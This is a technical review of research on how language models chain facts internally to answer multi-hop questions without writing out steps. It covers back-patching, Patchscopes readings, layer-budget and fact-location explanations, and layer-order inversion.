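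The transfer could also happen too early. In five of the six models Biran and colleagues tested, information first moved to the final token at a lower layer in wrong answers than in right ones. In Llama 3 8B it moved at layer 7.5, before the bridge was typically readable, which would mean that information moves from "Imagine" to "is" before "Imagine" encodes Lennon. But the comparison is flawed because blocking attention counted for right answers only if it made the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the text counted. The looser test could register an earlier transfer even if there were no real difference.

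Sometimes the model finds the bridge entity but gives it as the answer. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) reworded 568 queries about people from the same dataset in the form "Mozart's mother's spouse is". For each query, they compared how Llama 2 7B ranked three candidates, which in this example are Leopold (the correct answer), Maria (the bridge entity) and Constanze (Mozart's own spouse). The correct answer ranked first in 52.3 per cent of queries and the bridge entity in 42.4 per cent, so the bridge entity accounts for nearly nine in ten of the failures.

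Yu and colleagues traced these errors to information that the final token picks up from "mother" around layer 28, close to the top of the model. This information activates some of what the last few layers store about Maria's spouse, but it raises the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold". They say this partly supports the idea of hopping too late. The wording of their prompts may make the error more common, because a model reading from left to right processes "Mozart's mother" exactly as it would in a one-hop question, where "Maria" is the right answer.

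In small models trained from scratch, the chain can fail even when the bridge entity forms on time. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on invented facts and found strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5. The model learned to chain two facts if the second had appeared as a second hop in training, but failed if the second had appeared only on its own, even when the first fact was of exactly the same kind. The timing of the first hop therefore can't explain the difference between these successes and failures.

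### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues' other evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. If the bridge entity is resolved too late for the remaining layers to use it, moving it to an earlier layer should let the model answer correctly. They saved a token's hidden state after a source layer, say layer 20, then reran the query, replacing the token's state after a lower target layer, say layer 8, with the saved one. They tried every such pair of layers, first for the last token of the first hop and then for the final token. They counted a failed query as repaired if at least one pair produced the right answer.

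| Model | Possible pairs of layers | Repaired at end of first hop | Repaired at final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues take these rates, from 32 to 66 per cent, as strong support for their account that the upper layers sometimes lack what the second hop needs. The layer pairs where patching succeeded also roughly fit that account. In Llama 2 13B, most successful patches at the final token copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones, while patches at the end of the first hop almost never worked when the target layer was high.

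However, repair rates do not rise with the delay. Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate at the end of the first hop, although its bridge forms slightly earlier in wrong answers than in right ones. Llama 3 8B has the longest delay but the second-lowest rate. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but if back-patching worked by correcting a late bridge, longer delays would more naturally go with higher repair rates.

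### The missing control

The larger problem is that a query counts as a success if a patch between any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. If each patch had an independent 0.13 per cent chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed on about 47 per cent of queries, which is the success rate for Llama 3 8B at the final token. Chance probably explains less than this, because neighbouring layers hold similar states and their patches are therefore not independent. But a patch that disturbs the model enough to dislodge its first answer could well produce the right one, especially when the answer comes from a short list, such as countries. Biran and colleagues did not report how often a meaningless patch works, so the number of accidental successes is unknown.

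The finding that back-patching keeps 100 per cent of correct answers has the same weakness, because it too needs only one successful pair of layers per query. This test is easy to pass, since copying a state down by a single layer will usually change very little.

A fair test of back-patching would choose the pair of layers on one set of queries and measure how well that pair works on another. It would also patch in states from unrelated queries as a control and count how many correct answers each patch makes wrong. Biran and colleagues left the choice of layers to future work and said back-patching was not yet a practical way to answer questions. As of October 2026, no published study of two-hop text queries appears to have run the whole test, though several have run parts of it.

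In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) fixed the layers in advance, always copying hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B. They trained a classifier to choose which tokens to patch, and it chose nearly all of them. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.5 to 23.6 per cent, a net gain equal to only about 6 per cent of the questions the model had failed. Biran and colleagues' figure for the same model is above 40 per cent.

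That comparison understates how well back-patching works, because Jan and colleagues did not exclude questions whose individual facts the model didn't know. Written reasoning raised accuracy only to 27.4 per cent, which suggests that missing facts caused many of the failures. The fixed patch achieved more than half of that gain. So back-patching probably repairs some failures to chain facts, but using one pair of layers for every query repairs far fewer than using the best pair for each.

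Models that read images allow a more controlled comparison on a related problem. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, such a model must first recognise the glacier and then recall a fact about it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of these models and found that 11 recalled facts less accurately from pictures than from names. They then trained probes on five of the models. In the three LLaVA models, which lost more than a third of their accuracy, the pictured entity became readable only in the middle to late layers. In the other two, which lost little or no accuracy, it was readable from the early layers. This is better evidence that timing matters than the text-only studies provide, although the models also differ in how much image training they had.

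In the three LLaVA models, back-patching with ranges of layers fixed in advance repaired only 13 per cent of the questions that a model got wrong from the picture but its text-only parent got right from the name. Venhoff and colleagues also copied in feed-forward outputs from the text-only parent, which repaired 16 per cent at randomly chosen tokens and 35 per cent at tokens chosen for their expected effect. The random version is not a true control for back-patching, because it brings in information from another model. Still, 13 per cent is well below the rate for text under the any-pair rule.

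*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) had more success back-patching image tokens, closing on average about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text in three models across five tasks, including counting and factual recall. In most settings, the gains on pictures exceeded those from a control for the extra computation that a back-patch provides. Late representations therefore seem to reduce accuracy on pictures. The result may not carry over to text queries, though, because "Imagine" enters the model as a familiar word at the first layer.

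Yao and colleagues repeated back-patching on the text queries and added a second patch that copies the state at the end of the first hop to the final token. Back-patching worked better on queries where the model had completed the same second hop from another starting point, while the second patch usually worked better where the model had failed from every starting point. Yao and colleagues infer that back-patching strengthens a bridge entity that is present but too weak to trigger the second hop. Liu and colleagues also think back-patching succeeds by making up for weak recall in the early layers. On either interpretation, a successful back-patch is not evidence that the bridge entity was resolved too late.

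### A layer budget for the third hop

Biran and colleagues' timings can also test the layer-budget explanation directly. Suppose the bridge becomes readable at layer b and the answer at layer a in a model with L layers. The second hop then takes a − b layers. If every later hop takes the same number, the longest chain that fits is

2 + (L − a) / (a − b)

with the fraction rounded down. For right answers in Llama 3 8B, b is 8.9 and a is 13.5, so the second hop takes 4.6 layers and finishes with 18.5 layers to spare. A third hop would finish around layer 18, and the model would have room for six hops in all. The same calculation gives each of Biran and colleagues' other five models room for at least four.

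Other measurements leave much less room. The table applies the formula to four sets of timings, three for versions of Llama 3 8B and one for Qwen, all from two-hop queries that the models answered correctly.

| Measurements | Layers in model | Bridge readable | Answer readable | Hops that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 6 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5 |
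| Yao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 3 |
| Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 4.3 | 16.4 | 2 |

All three groups used Patchscopes, yet their estimates of how many layers the second hop takes in a Llama 3 8B model range from 4.6 to 12.5. The results are sensitive to the questions, model version and decoding details, all of which differ. Three hops fit comfortably within the model's layers in two of the four rows, only just fit in the third and narrowly don't fit in the fourth. These estimates vary too much to predict a collapse at exactly three hops.

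Even after Patchscopes can read an answer, the model may need more processing before it can give that answer. Biran and colleagues looked for the first layer whose own contribution at the final token pointed most strongly to the word the model produced. In Llama 3 8B this was at about layer 27, though they found such a layer in fewer than a fifth of correct answers. If every chain had to finish by layer 27, the model would have room for four hops by their timings but only two by Yao and colleagues'. However, the last layers may do this processing only because they come last, and a model with another hop to complete might do it in fewer layers.

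The third hop may also need a different number of layers than the second. It might need fewer, because the second bridge entity would already be at the final token and would not have to move. Longer chains may not follow the pattern at all. Liu and colleagues found that at three and four hops, the final answer can become readable before the bridge entities do.

The calculation is more decisive for two-hop failures. When Llama 3 8B gets a query wrong, the bridge becomes readable at layer 11.9 on average, with about 20 layers left. Even at Yao and colleagues' slower rate of 12.5 layers per hop, the model should reach the answer by layer 25. The average can hide queries in which the bridge forms near the top of the stack, and those may well run out of layers, but the typical failure does not. If the model can't get from Lennon to Ono in 20 layers, when a successful second hop takes between 5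 and 13, the problem is more likely what those layers store or what they have learned to do.

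## Whether later layers hold the facts that later hops need

The fact-location explanation can account for a failure even when 20 layers remain, because those layers may not store the required fact. When a model learns from a sentence such as "John Lennon was married to Yoko Ono", Lennon's name is available from the first layer. Early layers can therefore look up the fact, and training on the sentence doesn't reward storing a second copy in later layers.

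A third hop is harder because each fact in a chain must be stored in a later layer than the fact before it. A copy of "Yoko Ono was born in Japan" in the top layers could serve as the last hop in a chain of any length, but the model could not go on to Japan's currency unless it stored the currency fact in an even later layer. A fact therefore needs copies at several depths to be usable at the start, middle and end of chains.

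A model with too few copies of facts in its later layers could look like a model with too few layers. Suppose half of a model's facts have a copy that a second hop can use, and a quarter have one that a third hop can use. The model would answer 50 per cent of two-hop questions but only 12.5 per cent of three-hop questions, where compounding predicts 25 per cent. Accuracy would fall more steeply at the third hop, as it would if the model had run out of layers, even though it still has layers left.

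### A circuit that stores facts twice

The clearest evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts linking 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95 per cent of the facts.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its score on new combinations of composed facts had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. That score approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as much training, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions built from facts that had never been composed, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

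Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and a form of activation patching to trace how the trained model answered. The first five layers find the bridge entity, and the layers above look up the second fact. Before the model could generalise, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 but had little effect on the answer, and the model was mostly recalling memorised answers to whole questions.

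Wang and colleagues attribute the change to chaining needing less storage than memorising. In their main run, the training data combined 38,000 facts into about 274,000 two-hop questions. Memorising all the facts and answers means storing roughly 312,000 items. A model that chains stores the 38,000 facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as second hops, for a total of at most 76,000 items. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that needs less storage, and a stronger penalty made the change happen sooner.

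This also explains the failures. Training rewards copying a fact into the upper layers only if the fact appears as a second hop, so the model never makes a copy of the remaining 5 per cent. The layer-budget explanation can't account for the difference between successes and failures, because Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 held the correct bridge entity in both cases, leaving the model the same three layers.

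A second task suggests that the model can use facts it never combined in training, if it does not have to chain them. Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities by attributes such as age. The model can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, and it learned to compare entities whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

### Which position a fact has appeared in

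In the questions that Wang and colleagues' model failed, both hops used facts it had never seen composed. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested such facts in the first and second hops separately, and Zhang and colleagues later used the same design. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results after long training.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
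|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | About 100% |
| Never composed | Composed | Over 80% |
| Composed | Never composed | Near zero |
| Never composed | Never composed | Near zero |

The fact-location explanation predicts this asymmetry because only the second hop needs a copy of its fact in a later layer. The first hop starts from words in the question, as in a single-fact question, so a copy in an early layer is enough.

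In training, Ye and colleagues also used some facts as first hops but never as second hops. The model failed on questions that needed those facts as the second hop, and its accuracy on other questions did not change. It also learned sooner to answer questions whose second fact had appeared more often as a second hop.

These results count against the simplest training explanation, that enough chained questions teach a general skill. Wang and colleagues increased the number of training questions, the number of facts and the size of the model, but accuracy did not improve on facts that no chained training question had used. Training on chained questions did help with new combinations of facts, but only when those questions had used the facts being combined.

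There is less evidence on third hops. In Ye and colleagues' three-hop tests, the model could use a fact it had never seen composed in training only as the first hop. This is consistent with later hops needing their own copies of facts, but it doesn't show that a third hop needs a different copy from a second. A stricter test would use facts that appeared in training as second hops but never as third hops.

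### What the extra copies cost

A model that stores each fact twice has room for half as many facts. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used this to infer how models answer two-hop questions. They trained small models, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on invented people who each had 17 relations to other people, such as "mother" or "boss". They estimated how much information each model had stored and compared that amount with the limit of about 2 bits per parameter reported in earlier research.

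For 1,000 people, the relations alone take up about 170,000 bits if the model stores each fact once and 340,000 if it stores each fact twice. Memorising every two-hop answer separately would take about 2.9 million bits. For models that answered immediately, the measurements best fitted two copies of each fact. Models that wrote out the intermediate step appeared to need only one copy, as expected if they reuse the early layers.

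This evidence is indirect. Johnston and colleagues' models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, not 2. Linear probes could barely detect the bridge entity, even in models that seemed to be chaining facts. The models also failed when the first fact had never been composed with another, a case that Ye and colleagues' models eventually learned to handle.

Work on editing facts suggests that pretrained models also store copies of a fact at different depths. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), a model recalls a fact from shallow feed-forward layers when asked for it directly, but from deeper ones when it is a later hop. Existing editing methods changed only the shallow layers. The model could then use the new fact at the start of a chain but failed when the fact came later.

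Pretrained models therefore seem to have deeper copies of at least some facts, and the fact-location explanation can apply only to facts without a deeper copy. If ordinary text uses facts about countries as later steps more often than facts about years, the explanation might account for why models in 2024 did much better on questions whose intermediate answer was a country than on those where it was a year, but nobody appears to have tested this.

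### Supplying the missing facts

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the failure by teaching the missing facts to the upper layers of their eight-layer model. They first confirmed that layers 6 to 8 do little lookup for single-fact questions. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in those layers hardly affected single-fact answers, while blocking the corresponding attention in two-hop questions reduced accuracy to almost zero.

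They then trained layers 6 to 8 directly on the never-composed facts. As input, they used hidden states for entities and relations collected after layer 5 in two-hop questions, so each fact reached the upper layers in the form a second hop would need. The extra training contained no two-hop questions about the never-composed facts. After 3.5 million steps of ordinary training, 7,750 steps of this extra training substantially improved accuracy on questions that used those facts as second hops.

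The form of the input matters as well as the layer. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the top four layers on the vectors that normally enter the bottom layer. The model became almost perfect when a composed fact led to a never-composed one, but it got only about 4 per cent right when both facts were never-composed. When a never-composed fact led to a composed one, its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about 6 per cent.

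Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data, repeating each individual fact with a placeholder token that moved it into the position of the second hop. An ordinary eight-layer model then reached 100% accuracy on two-hop questions about facts it had never seen combined, compared with nearly zero without the repeated facts.

This worked only when the composed facts appeared in the new format along with the never-composed ones. When Venuto and Venuto removed the two-hop training examples, the model failed on all two-hop questions. They suggest that the shared format links the never-composed facts to the lookup that the model learned from the composed ones. The entity's name still enters at the first layer, so the format doesn't force a fact into the upper layers. The result therefore shows that eight layers are enough, but not where the model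 stored the facts.

Sharing weights between layers, as looped models do, is another way to make facts available in later layers. When Wang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, their model also learned, though slowly, to chain facts it had never seen combined.

### Invented facts in Llama 3 and GPT-4o

The strongest evidence against the fact-location explanation comes from larger, pretrained models. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes fine-tuning on 693 invented chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included both facts and the two-hop question (for example, where Russ's spouse was born) for 450 chains, and only the two facts for the other 243.

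The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the 243 missing questions. All four recalled the single facts and did well when they could write out their reasoning, but scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities the researchers could measure, assigned the right city hardly more probability than a random city from the test answers.

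Results were better when only the first fact was invented. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the real facts about 65 per cent of the time and answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly.

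The researchers found this surprising, but the fact-location explanation predicts it. Only the second fact needs a copy in later layers, and that fact came from pretraining, which could have provided one. The invented fact came first in all 17 of their datasets. Reversing the order, so that a real fact leads to an invented one, would test the explanation, which predicts that the model should then fail.

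In the same study, the researchers tested the explanation directly. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts while updating only layers 12 to 24. Finally, they trained all the layers on the two-hop questions, and ran the whole sequence twice. This procedure should have stored each second fact in later layers than the fact that led to it. The model's predictions improved slightly but stayed close to chance.

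This null result counts against the simple version of the explanation, in which a fact only has to be in the right layers. But the evidence is limited because training in stages also damaged single-fact recall, and the last stage could have moved facts between layers.

Training also included only 450 chained questions covering 900 facts, or half a question per fact, compared with about seven per fact in Wang and colleagues' main run. By their storage argument, memorising 450 answers takes as much storage as copying 450 second facts into the upper layers, so training did little to favour chaining. *Lessons* acknowledges that its mix of questions may have put too little pressure on the model to chain.

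They also argue that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, a pair of facts would be in the right order half the time, so storage order alone should leave accuracy at about 50 per cent. This argument is less persuasive than their experiment, because if training puts most single facts in the same early layers, as in the fact-location explanation, the model will usually retrieve the bridge entity too late for the second hop, and accuracy could be far below 50 per cent.

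The researchers suggest a different cause. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to represent Hay as an answer to produce. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from Hay as a word in the input. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the first representation in place of the second, and the two may not match.

That would help reconcile the null result with Zhang and colleagues' success. In the Llama experiment, layers 12 to 24 learned about Hay from questions that contained her name. Zhang and colleagues' upper layers learned from hidden states taken from two-hop questions, where the bridge entity already had the form in which it reaches later layers. Later layers may need to hold the fact and also recognise the bridge entity in that form. Venuto and Venuto cite 2026 work on a model called DiscoLoop, in which Fu and others find a problem with representations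 even in looped transformers.

The failure in Llama may also begin at the first hop. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones. If the model never identifies Hay, it doesn't matter which layers store her birthplace.

### Failures with the fact in reach

Models can follow much longer chains when the facts are in the prompt, which the fact-location explanation accounts for more easily than the layer-budget explanation. Attention can read the prompt at every layer, so the next fact is still available when a bridge entity appears. Llama 3 8B chained some invented facts from the prompt without fine-tuning. It also scored above zero after fine-tuning on documents that contained both facts, but this may reflect a shortcut, because such documents link the first entity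 directly to the answer.

Storage depth can't easily explain one group of failures that Yao and colleagues found, in which a model can't get from "Imagine" to John Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono, but can get to her from another Lennon song. Unless the model used a shortcut for the second song, it has a copy of the marriage fact that a second hop can use. The bridge entity, Lennon in this example, also didn't arrive late in these failures.

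A mismatch in representation could explain these cases. Ye and colleagues found that early in training, a small model represents the same bridge entity differently depending on which fact led to it. The representations become more alike as the model learns to chain facts. At one stage, the logit lens identified 81 per cent of the bridge entities that came from never-composed facts, but the model still could not use them for a second hop. Likewise, "Lennon" may be readable after "Imagine" but not in a form that the later layers can use.

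Liu and colleagues could read the final answer to four-hop questions in Llama 3 before they could read the first bridge entity. Neither storage depth nor the layer budget explains this result, because both explanations assume that the model follows the order of the chain.

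## Evidence that hops are not resolved in layer order

Liu and colleagues use the term layer-order inversion for this pattern, in which the final answer becomes readable at a lower layer than the first bridge entity. Most earlier studies of hidden states used only two-hop questions, while theirs went up to four hops. If the inversion reflects how models reach their answers, premise 1 of the layer-budget argument is false.

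### Where the answer first becomes readable

The researchers used MQuAKE questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly and whose individual facts each model also knew. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the starting entity ("Imagine") and at the last token of the question, and recorded the lowest layer at which Patchscopes decoded each entity in the chain. The table gives the means of these layers before and after one of their noise filters.

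| Model | Hops | First bridge, at starting entity | Answer, at last token | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

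On average, the answer appears at an earlier layer than the first bridge only for Llama 3's four-hop questions. On Llama 3's three-hop questions, the answer comes after the first bridge but before the second, which doesn't become readable at "Imagine" until layer 7.4. In GPT-J, the answer never comes before the first bridge on average, though the four-hop figures are based on only 42 questions.

Liu and colleagues also counted inversions in individual questions for Llama 3, using only questions where Patchscopes could read both the first bridge and the answer. The answer was readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge in 37 per cent of 258 two-hop questions, 46 per cent of 185 three-hop questions and 70 per cent of 116 four-hop questions. Their main text reports no inversion at two hops, which is true on average, but more than a third of these two-hop questions were inverted. Either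 Llama 3 often resolves two-hop questions out of order, or the method often gets the order wrong.

### Noise in the early layers

There is good reason to doubt the Patchscopes results, because Liu and colleagues warn that the method can produce random text when it reads shallow layers, and that this text often mentions common countries and cities. They record the lowest layer with a match, so one chance mention is enough to place an entity at too low a layer.

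Liu and colleagues followed Biran and colleagues' procedure, which makes 96 attempts per layer. Suppose a random continuation has a 0.2 per cent chance of naming a particular country, and the attempts are independent. Patchscopes would then name that country at least once in the first five layers about 62 per cent of the time, even if the hidden states contained no information about it. These chance matches would produce inversions if the answers to long questions tend to be common names, such as those of countries, and the first bridges tend to be less common ones, such as those of people.

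In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on invented people with randomly assigned attributes, then used the original model to describe the trained version's hidden states. With Patchscopes, the original model named the right favourite sport 24 per cent of the time and the right board game 27 per cent, but scored 10 per cent or less on the other four attributes. Li and colleagues think the two higher scores are probably luck, because there are few sports and games to choose from and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer.

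To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues compared each generated text with the original question and discarded the least similar texts. A pooled filter ranked the texts from all questions together, and a per-question filter, used in the table, ranked each question's texts separately. They also tried ignoring all readings below a chosen layer. Mild filtering changed little, so they reported results after discarding 90 per cent of the texts. Llama 3's four-hop inversion remained, but the gap between answer and bridge shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 with the per-question filter and 0.2 with the pooled filter.

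The per-question filter moved some readings much further. Before filtering, Patchscopes decoded the answer to three-hop questions from "Imagine" at layer 2.6 in Llama 3, earlier than either bridge entity. After filtering, it did so at layer 6.8. Many of the earliest readings were probably noise, and some noise may remain, since an accidental mention of Japan can look relevant to a question about a country. Liu and colleagues do not report a stronger control, which would read hidden states from unrelated questions and count how often the same answer appears.

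The layers after the copy can also supply an answer that the original state did not contain. Li and colleagues tested this by teaching invented facts to the model that described the state but not to the model under study. Patchscopes still produced the "right" attributes 24 to 50 per cent of the time. Some of these were surely lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Liu and colleagues used the same model in both roles, so we can't tell from their readings which run found the answer.

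### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending Geva and colleagues' account of how models recall single facts. They propose that the shallow layers recall many entities related to the question at once, with different strengths, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer. For example, "Imagine" might bring up Lennon and Ono while the last token, which can draw on the whole question, already brings up Japan and the yen, so the model can start to recall the yen before it has finished with Lennon.

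They describe the probability of the right answer as a sum over different routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(e₁ | e₀, r₀) × … × P(eₖ | eₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes

The chain term normally shrinks with every hop, because each hop multiplies it by another probability below 1. The direct term need not shrink, so direct recall can account for a growing share of correct answers as chains get longer. This would explain why inversion is more common at four hops than at two. But the sum of the two terms has the same form as the shortcut formula used for the MQuAKE accuracy scores, so direct recall cannot be distinguished from shortcuts by accuracy alone.

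The account also gives two reasons why a model that knows every fact can still fail. When the model answered incorrectly, Patchscopes decoded later entities less often in the shallow layers, especially at the last token, which suggests weak recall. In the deeper layers, the right answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities, which suggests weak selection.

Weak selection is almost the same thing as the failure, since a model about to give the wrong answer will usually rank the right one low in the late layers. Weak recall is more informative because it appears earlier, but it doesn't favour this account over the others. If a model has no copy of a fact in the layers where a later hop needs it, the entity the fact leads to should also be hard to read.

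### Whether the model uses the early answer

An answer readable at layer 4 matters for the depth limit only if the model uses it. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues used activation patching. In one run, they added random noise to the representation of the starting entity. They then copied states from that run into a normal run, one at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

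In GPT-J, disturbing the shallow layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disturbing the starting entity, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing the last tokens did much less damage than disturbing the starting entity. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the strongest version of the paper's claim were true, because the answer comes before the first bridge on average in Llama 3, while GPT-J's averages show no inversion.

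Even GPT-J's result doesn't show that the model uses an early answer. Adding noise to "Imagine" changes everything that later states derive from the song, including its name, Lennon and any early trace of the yen. Copying in a noisy state removes all of these at once, so the loss could come from any of them.

Other work confirms that models can represent information they don't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, found that when a model was shown Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" could be read in its hidden states whatever the task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those states, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

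Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer states in image models changed the object count, although a probe could recover little about the count from those states. A language model might likewise use its representation of Lennon before Patchscopes can decode it. The hops could then appear out of order even if the model resolved them in order.

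### Swapping the bridge entity

A more direct test of premise 1 is to change the bridge entity and check whether the answer changes to match. In the study of Claude models, researchers did this with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". For each word, they found a direction in the hidden state that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They then swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, which changed the answer from 8 to 6.

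Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new bridge entity 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" component might already have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the bridge took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, as premise 1 predicts. The failed swaps are hard to interpret, because the model may have bypassed the bridge or the swap may have changed too little of it.

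*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the dataset Liu and colleagues also used. It replaced the hidden state at the end of the first hop with the model's state for a different entity, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". Llama 3 8B Instruct and two Qwen models gave the answer that fitted the new entity 57 to 68 per cent of the time. This probably overstates how much the models normally rely on the bridge entity. In a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine", the original state also carries the name of the song, so replacing it can also remove a direct route from the song to the answer.

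Shi also blocked attention to the bridge from a chosen layer upwards. Llama 3 kept at least 90 per cent of its correct answers only if the block began at layer 18 or higher. Liu and colleagues could read the answers to two-hop questions in a version of the same model at about layer 10. This suggests that the model had not settled on its answer by then, because blocking the bridge after layer 10 should otherwise have done little harm. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for simpler prompts, the layer where information becomes available from the layer where it starts to control the output.

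There is less evidence on longer chains. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used 40 multi-hop questions about national flags, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the country with a given flag. Changing the country could shift the answer, in one case from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", but changing the capital as well gave better control.

The Claude researchers also followed Opus 4.5 as it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 began to rise together in the middle layers. Then 21 reached the top rank around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. So at least in arithmetic, which does not require looking up facts about entities, results can start to emerge in parallel but reach the top rank in sequence.

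None of this directly contradicts Liu and colleagues' four-hop result. Llama 3's early answers appear at layer 4 of 32, and the Claude researchers could read little in the first third of the layers. Shi tested only two-hop chains, where inversion is least common. But the swaps show that models often use the bridge entity, and measurements of readability alone can't rule this out.

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) suggests another way in which recall can be parallel. The researchers asked four models about celebrities' birthplaces and found that several candidate countries became active in the middle layers. These countries then faded as the matching answers rose, in roughly the same order of strength as the countries had been. From about two-thirds of the way up the model, the scores of 117 countries predicted more than half of the variation in the final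 answers' scores. The researchers did not test whether the countries caused the answers. If the countries did, the model was following several possible chains at once, but each chain still ran in order, so working in parallel would not save any layers.

### Separating parallel recall from shortcuts

Shortcuts could also explain the inversion, because Liu and colleagues did not remove questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, or questions whose starting entity and answer often appear together in text. Llama 3's accuracy on MQuAKE is even consistent with shortcuts producing all its correct four-hop answers. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that models sometimes compute the intermediate step and sometimes go straight to the answer.

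Shortcuts do not explain all of the data. They could also account for most of GPT-J's correct four-hop answers, but on average, GPT-J's answer becomes readable well after its first bridge does. Still, a readable bridge does not rule out a shortcut. A model may recall Lennon at "Imagine" because the song is his, even if answering the question does not require it.

Parallel recall and shortcuts are hard to separate even in principle. Liu and colleagues say a shortcut occurs when the early recall of later entities directly decides the answer. The useful difference is whether the mechanism works for combinations that no training text has linked. A process that recalls separate facts and combines them might work in those cases, but a direct association between "Imagine" and the yen would not.

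A good test would need a model with public training data, so researchers could find four-hop questions whose starting entity and answer never appear together in it. They would measure inversion on these questions, using states from unrelated questions to estimate the noise. If inversion disappeared, shortcuts or noise would be the likely cause of the earlier inversion. If it remained, they could replace Lennon with another musician, starting from the lowest layers and moving up, and see what changed at the last token.

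| Early reading of the answer | Final answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to fit the new musician | Changes | The model used the bridge before Patchscopes could read it |
| Stays the same | Changes | The early answer was readable, but the model did not rely on it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model reached the answer without the bridge |

The last result would support parallel recall only if the same swap did change answers to two-hop questions. Otherwise, the swap might not work at all. No published study appears to have run the whole test.

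### What parallel recall would mean for the depth limit

At ten layers per hop, as in the earlier example, the four-hop chain to the yen needs 40 layers. If the model can recall Lennon and Ono together in one ten-layer step, the chain needs only 30. If it can recall every entity together, the depth needed for recall and selection would not depend on the length of the chain, so there would be no fixed maximum number of hops.

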